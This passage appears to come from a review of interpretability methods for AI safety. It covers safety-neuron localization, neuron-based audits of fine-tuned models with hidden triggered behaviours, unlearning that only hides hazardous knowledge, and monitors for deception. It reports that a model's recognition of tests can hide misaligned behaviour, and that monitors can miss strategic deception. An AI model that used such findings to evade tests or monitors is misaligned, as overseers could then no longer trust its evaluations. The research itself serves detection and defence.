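Li and colleagues describe most of these overlaps as low to moderate, since a region that did not depend on the data would score 1. The measure is strict, so the results for Wanda and SafeNeuron in the first column are better than they look. The results in the last column are more damaging because much of what the searches agreed on also mattered for harmless requests, so the parts that seemed specific to safety varied most with the data.

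Smaller regions also overlapped less. With SNIP on Llama-2-7B, the overlap was 0.42 when the region contained the top 9% of weights and 0.29 when it contained the top 1%.

A replication can look more successful than it is when its datasets are too similar. The nine new datasets for SafeNeuron were very similar and came from one source. In Llama-3-8B, when the researchers started with the original dataset and added the new ones, the last addition lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, which suggested that the overlap was settling. When they started with the new datasets and added the original one last, the overlap fell by 23.7%, a disagreement that more samples from the new source would have hidden.

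They also ran searches on single categories of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning tended to produce more similar regions (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). The correlations were much weaker for SafeNeuron (0.12 to 0.28), so similarity in meaning explains only part of the disagreement between regions.

### One method found no clear boundary

SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first replicated. The first stage compares the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests at each layer. The vectors for the two kinds of request are similar in the first few layers and start to separate in the middle ones. Li and colleagues saw this pattern with all ten sets of harmful requests, in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Phi-3.

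The next step is to find the region's exact boundaries by testing how different ranges of layers affect over-refusal, which is when a model rejects a harmless question such as "How to kill a Python process?" The original code for counting refusals was not available, so the researchers tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge. The judge's labels closely matched a human's, but neither approach reproduced the original number of refusals for Llama 2.

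The boundary also changed with the question set. Across three sets, the possible upper boundaries were layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2 and layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama 3. The researchers concluded that they could not identify a consistent region. The claim that models begin to distinguish harmful requests in their middle layers therefore replicated, but the claim about exactly which layers are responsible for safety did not. This fits the earlier evidence that findings about approximate depth tend to replicate better than findings about particular components.

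### Using neurons without claiming a unique location

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could help with safety work in open-weight models. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. Neither method required training a new tool on labelled examples.

The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer with good labels would therefore probably do better with a classifier. Neurons are more attractive for new kinds of harm for which nobody has collected examples yet.

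They also worked about as well for steering as trained methods did. Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found in their companion post that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is partly why it can be used for steering.

Another test was an audit of fine-tuned models. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), reports that it used 68 LoRA adapters, 58 of which gave a model a hidden behaviour. The other ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

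| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the main directions of change from fine-tuning | 61% |
| Both of these, plus neuron readings | 75% |

The neuron readings therefore added 14 percentage points, and the rest of the improvement came from steering. The readings were most useful when the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. One model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027, and none of the audit prompts mentioned that year. With neuron readings, the auditor identified the behaviour in all three attempts.

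Comparing neurons this way makes sense because fine-tuning preserves their numbering and, according to Shone and Dunlap, reuses functions they acquired in pretraining. An auditor needs the original model, which outsiders may not have. The 75% covers only models with hidden behaviours, so it doesn't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a clean one. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using the training descriptions as a guide, so errors shared by the auditor and grader could have affected the scores.

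### Hazardous knowledge that only seems to be gone

Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The usual test is multiple choice, with four lettered answers per question. Some of the models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, so they appeared to have forgotten the material.

The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the answers themselves. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In some of them, changing a few neurons brought back answers that unlearning had suppressed.

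Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Their result does not show that all of the original ability remains, because recognising the right answer among four is easier than producing or using it. But it does show that a low score on the usual test is poor evidence of removal. Microsoft Research also warns in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) that standard tests can overstate forgetting. If unlearning only hides knowledge, that may explain why it worked about as well in random places in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

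### Would freezing a safety region keep a model safe?

One reason to look for a safety region is to freeze it during later fine-tuning. The evidence that this preserves safety is mixed. Li and colleagues cite the original SafeNeuron and SafeLayer studies, which found that freezing preserved safety during fine-tuning, and the original study of SNIP and Wanda, which found that freezing did not protect against fine-tuning attacks. These studies froze different parts, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

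Small changes can weaken safety behaviour, but freezing the parts involved guarantees safety only if no change elsewhere could have the same effect. In the invented French example, the 25 neurons add 5 to the margin on a French question, and the rest of the model subtracts 4. If a developer freezes all 25 and later training makes the rest of the model subtract 6, the margin falls from 1 to −1 and the model answers in English, although the frozen neurons work exactly as before.

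In a real model, even the frozen neurons might behave differently, because changes in earlier layers can alter their inputs. Freezing neurons that also affect helpfulness could make later training less effective. Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons may take over the function of a frozen region, or that safety may depend on different parts of the model for different requests, but they did not test either explanation.

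They present their study as a test of whether the methods are consistent, not as evidence that the methods are useless. A region found with one dataset might still protect a model against requests from another, just as Bayat Makou and colleagues' different circuits could do the same job. Measuring overlap between regions can't show whether it would. A direct test would freeze a region found with one dataset, fine-tune the model, measure its safety on other kinds of harmful request, and compare the result with that from freezing a random region of the same size.

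## What evidence should a claim supply before a safety intervention relies on it?

The evidence a claim needs depends on how a developer plans to use the claim. An alarm based on a few neurons only has to detect the behaviour, but a company that tells a regulator which parts of its model produce a decision has to be right about the location. Three proposals from 2026 set general standards for interpretability claims but don't specify which tests a particular safety measure needs.

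### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state their identification assumptions, an econometrics term for what must be true for an experiment to support its conclusion. For example, if patching an attention head restores the right answer, the patch had an effect, but that does not prove the model normally uses this head. The patch might have activated a second route to the answer that is usually inactive, and the size of the effect cannot rule this out.

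They list three assumptions behind activation patching:

- The chosen parts account for every causal route to the behaviour.
- Patching does not activate routes that are normally dormant.
- The score reflects the behaviour that the researcher cares about.

The first assumption fails for the "John gave a drink to" task in GPT-2, where two circuits that share few edges both gave the right answers. Ablating neurons found by a probe requires other assumptions, including that the model concentrates the concept in a few places. If the model spreads the concept widely, ablating those neurons may do nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

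Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers on four dimensions:

| Question about each paper | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give the basis for it? | None gave a basis; 2 made an explicit causal claim and 8 implied one |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None had a section on them; 6 discussed them partly and 4 did not |
| Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? | None had a full test; 3 had a partial one and 7 had none |
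| Does the paper treat a good score as causal support without stating the assumptions separately? | 5 did, 3 partly did and 2 did not |

The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both about how such scores can mislead.

Lin and Liu's sample was small and deliberately chosen, and one person coded it. In their follow-up audit, two people coded 30 papers and found no section on assumptions in any of them. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found a section in the main text. They also agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26). The first, smaller audit is therefore better evidence that such sections are missing, but neither audit shows how common the problem is across the field.

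The proposed rule has five parts:

1. The abstract states whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the researchers test it, estimate how much a violation would matter, or state what result would count against it.
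5. The paper explains how its conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Most of this requires only some extra writing. Lin and Liu acknowledge that researchers could fill the section with boilerplate, and ask reviewers to watch for it. A disclosed assumption could also be false, so a developer would need further tests.

### Shared guidelines for auditors

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, then turn the lessons into common guidelines. They motivate the proposal with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made a direct comparison impossible.

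One example audit involves an imaginary model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. A study has used activation patching to identify the components behind the model's decision. The auditors fix the exact model version, check that the altered prompts are realistic, and reproduce the main results with new random seeds. The study passes these checks but fails on its score, which counts a component as important if patching it raises the probability of "urgent".

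Invented numbers show why this is a problem. Suppose patching one component has this effect:

| | "Urgent" | "Not urgent" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After patching | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

In an imaginary audit, intervening on a component raises the probability of "urgent" by half, but "not urgent" is still twice as likely. The difference between the two logits is unchanged, so the component has no influence on the choice between them. A replication would repeat the mistake of crediting the component because it would use the same score, the probability of "urgent". The researchers have to redo the study with a different score before a hospital can rely on it.

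Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation of a circuit against ten guidelines. A sample explanation passed eight, but it did not report results from several random seeds or explore what happens when the search must choose between equally good parts. Both omissions matter for claims of unique localization. The tool only checks whether an explanation reports the right kinds of evidence and does not assess whether that evidence is sound. The platform is still a proposal.

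### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three tests of a claim. It should be falsifiable, meaning some result could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning researchers find the same mechanism on repeated runs and after small changes. And it should be predictive, meaning researchers can use it to forecast what the model will do in untested conditions.

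A translation example shows why reproducibility is not enough. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and a researcher finds a neuron that determines the masculine form. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might therefore detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or it might detect men, which would not. The finding would replicate on similar text under either explanation. Only new kinds of sentences, such as ones about a female doctor, can show which explanation is right.

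Lee, Liu and colleagues rate four families of methods, by judgement rather than measurement, and conclude that none meets all three standards. They rate sparse autoencoders as failing on reproducibility and attention maps as failing all three standards. They rate probing as reproducible, which fits the accuracy of many hallucination detectors, since it is stable, but not the lists of neurons those detectors use, which are unstable.

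### Matching the evidence to the use

The scheme below is based on the evidence in the preceding sections and is not a published standard. It covers four uses of a localization claim.

| Use | Grade of claim needed | Tests | If a test fails | When to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detection | Accuracy and false alarms in domains that the search did not use | Use the monitor only where it works | After fine-tuning, or when people start using the model for something new |
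| Steering | Causal influence | Comparison with matched random parts that get equally optimised edits; side effects | Drop the claim about location and judge the edit by its results; withdraw it if it does harm | After fine-tuning or a change to the edit |
| Removal | Causal influence, with no working substitutes | Search for substitutes; attempts to bring the behaviour back | Treat the behaviour as suppressed and keep other safeguards | After any further training |
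| Assurance to a regulator | The grade that the company asserts, which is unique localization if it names specific parts | Searches by independent analysts | File only the broader finding on which the analysts agree | For every version that the filing covers |

A separately trained model needs a new search as well as new tests, because neuron numbers don't carry over.

A monitor can work even if the neurons it reads have no effect on the behaviour. Wang and Veitch require stronger evidence because the monitor could miss a change elsewhere in the model. That risk is a good reason to repeat the tests after every update. If the model stays fixed, a developer can directly measure how many cases the monitor misses.

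A claim used for steering needs an intervention test and, as the truthfulness experiments showed, a comparison with equally optimised edits to random parts. Even a strong effect does not justify naming the parts after the behaviour. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning a meaning to an attention head only because it affects behaviour, carries readable information and has a reversible ablation effect. Researchers should also run matched intervention tests.

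Showing that an intervention removed knowledge is harder, because experiments with planted knowledge found that a model can stop giving an answer while the weights that store it barely change.

For assurance, agreement matters because the regulator cannot easily check the claim directly. Mahale's filability rule is one way to measure agreement. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that policymakers and auditors mainly need summaries of the whole system. A broad finding may therefore be more useful to them than a list of neurons, and it may also be more likely to survive a second analysis. According to the same paper, proving that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is a largely unsolved problem, even when the weights are public.

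### A worked example: 20 neurons and deception

Suppose a team uses sales role-plays to find 20 neurons that predict when its model will deceive a user, and proposes to suppress them. The numbers in this example are invented.

Before testing, the team fixes the list of neurons and sets aside new scenarios. It defines deception as a statement that contradicts information in the model's prompt and helps the model reach its assigned goal, so that ordinary mistakes don't count. It also writes down in advance what kind of result would permit or stop each use:

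| Test, in order | Would permit | Would stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring: detect deception in new domains | AUROC of 0.85 or more | AUROC near 0.5 |
| 2. Steering: suppress the neurons on new prompts | Deception falls from 20% to 10%, but stays near 20% with random neurons | Random neurons work as well |
| 3. Steering: optimise the edits to both groups | Located neurons reach 6%, random ones 12% | Both reach about 6% |
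| 4. Steering: check side effects | Other abilities change by a point or two | The model refuses 8 points fewer harmful requests |
| 5. Removal: search again without the 20 neurons | No other set controls deception | Another set works as well |
| 6. Removal: try to bring deception back | It stays near zero after rewording and further training | It returns to 17% |
| 7. Assurance: ask outside analysts to search | They name mostly the same neurons | They name mostly different ones |

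In test 1, the detector scores 0.88 on negotiations, 0.86 on tutoring and 0.57 on reports about code. The team can use it for the first two but not for the third. The team must also count false alarms. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers contain 100 deceptive ones. A monitor that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers will raise 80 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. Such a monitor could select answers for closer review, but it should not block them automatically.

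Suppression passes test 2, halving deception while random sets have almost no effect. The team also checks different wordings of the same scenarios, using a consistency score from Barez and colleagues:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect across wordings / average squared effect)

If suppression lowers deception by 12, 12 and 3 points on three wordings, the variance is 18 and the average square is 99, so the score is 1 − 18/99, or 0.82. The score is high even though suppression hardly works on the third wording, so the team should report the worst result along with it.

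In Test 3, optimised edits reduce deception to 7% when applied to the located neurons and to between 6% and 9% when applied to random sets, which counts against the localization claim. The team can no longer justify steering by saying that it found where deception happens. It can still propose the edit as an ordinary intervention if the edit works better than instructing the model to be honest or fine-tuning it a little.

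For test 4, Barez and colleagues define specificity in the same survey as the effect on the target divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. The original suppression changes deception by 10 points, mathematics by 1, refusals by 1 and the ability to write dishonest fictional characters by 3, so its specificity is 10/15, or 0.67. This score depends on which controls the team picks and treats all changes as equally serious, so a large loss of refusals should stop deployment whatever the score. The team finds no such loss and confirms that the model still answers questions fully, because a model that evades every question would rarely deceive anyone. These results are enough evidence for suppression to go ahead.

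The neurons fail both removal tests. A new search finds another 20 neurons that reduce deception by 9 points, and brief training on unrelated customer-service chats brings the deception rate back to 17%. The team should not give the model more access or drop other safeguards on the grounds that it can no longer deceive.

In test 7, two outside groups use their own methods and find 4 and 6 of the original neurons among the 20 each identifies. Both also conclude that the middle layers matter most. The company should leave the list of neurons out of its filing. It could report the finding about the middle layers if further analysts agree, along with the measured effect of suppression.

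Three months later, the team fine-tunes the model. The neurons' index numbers don't change, so the team can repeat tests 1 to 4 on the same list, with new scenarios, before turning the monitor and suppression back on.

### Does a useful intervention need a true location?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, argues for judging interpretability research by its practical results. Its main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it to weaken that recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. This partly repaired a test that had stopped working, even though the researchers understood little of what was happening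 inside the model.

Google DeepMind recommends measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. Orgad and colleagues similarly want researchers to show that their findings improve decisions outside interpretability, and to compare their results with those of prompting and fine-tuning. They cite a benchmark on which these simpler methods often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

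This objection is right about steering, so the team in the example could still suppress its neurons after test 3. It doesn't extend to removal or to a filing that names specific parts, where a claim can be false despite a good result today. Someone also has to define what counts as working, as Lan and colleagues point out. Google DeepMind similarly warns that a lie detector that responds only when a model openly plans to lie could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. The essay also describes a core difficulty in work on test recognition, which is confirming that a behaviour depends on that recognition and is not a side effect of the steering.

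### Would strict standards halt useful work?

A researcher who reports an interesting group of neurons doesn't need to run all seven tests. Full testing takes a lot of resources, and Barez and colleagues admit that their own framework could require too many for large studies. Orgad and colleagues also defend exploratory research that has no immediate use. Whoever wants to rely on the neurons should do the testing, and only for the intended use. Testing a monitor, for example, doesn't require optimised edits or outside analysts.

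Some checks take little extra work. The five diagnostics that Cavus and colleagues propose mostly require training a few more small classifiers. AI agents could reduce the work needed for other checks, but they are not yet dependable enough to replace independent analysts. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, scored only 48% on safety topics in tests by Wang and colleagues, well below the researchers' own system.

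### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

These thresholds are largely arbitrary. Cavus and colleagues' biomedical neurons missed the 0.7 cut-off for overlap between repeated searches by only 0.01. For two lists of 20 neurons, that cut-off means sharing at least 17, and there is no theoretical reason to accept 17 but reject 16. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds like these may lack a theoretical basis and need calibration against experience.

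A threshold set in advance can prevent a team from deciding what counts as success after seeing the results. The team should also report the underlying number and check whether another reasonable threshold would change its decision. Mahale tried nine alternative sets of boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" circuits. The share of analysis pairs that disagreed stayed between 70% and 77%, so the main conclusion did not depend on where the boundaries lay.

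Where possible, the threshold should reflect the consequences of being wrong. In the worked example, a company with enough staff to review 2,000 false alarms per 100,000 answers could accept a monitor that another company would have to reject. Overlap between repeated searches would matter little to either company, because a monitor doesn't depend on a unique set of neurons.
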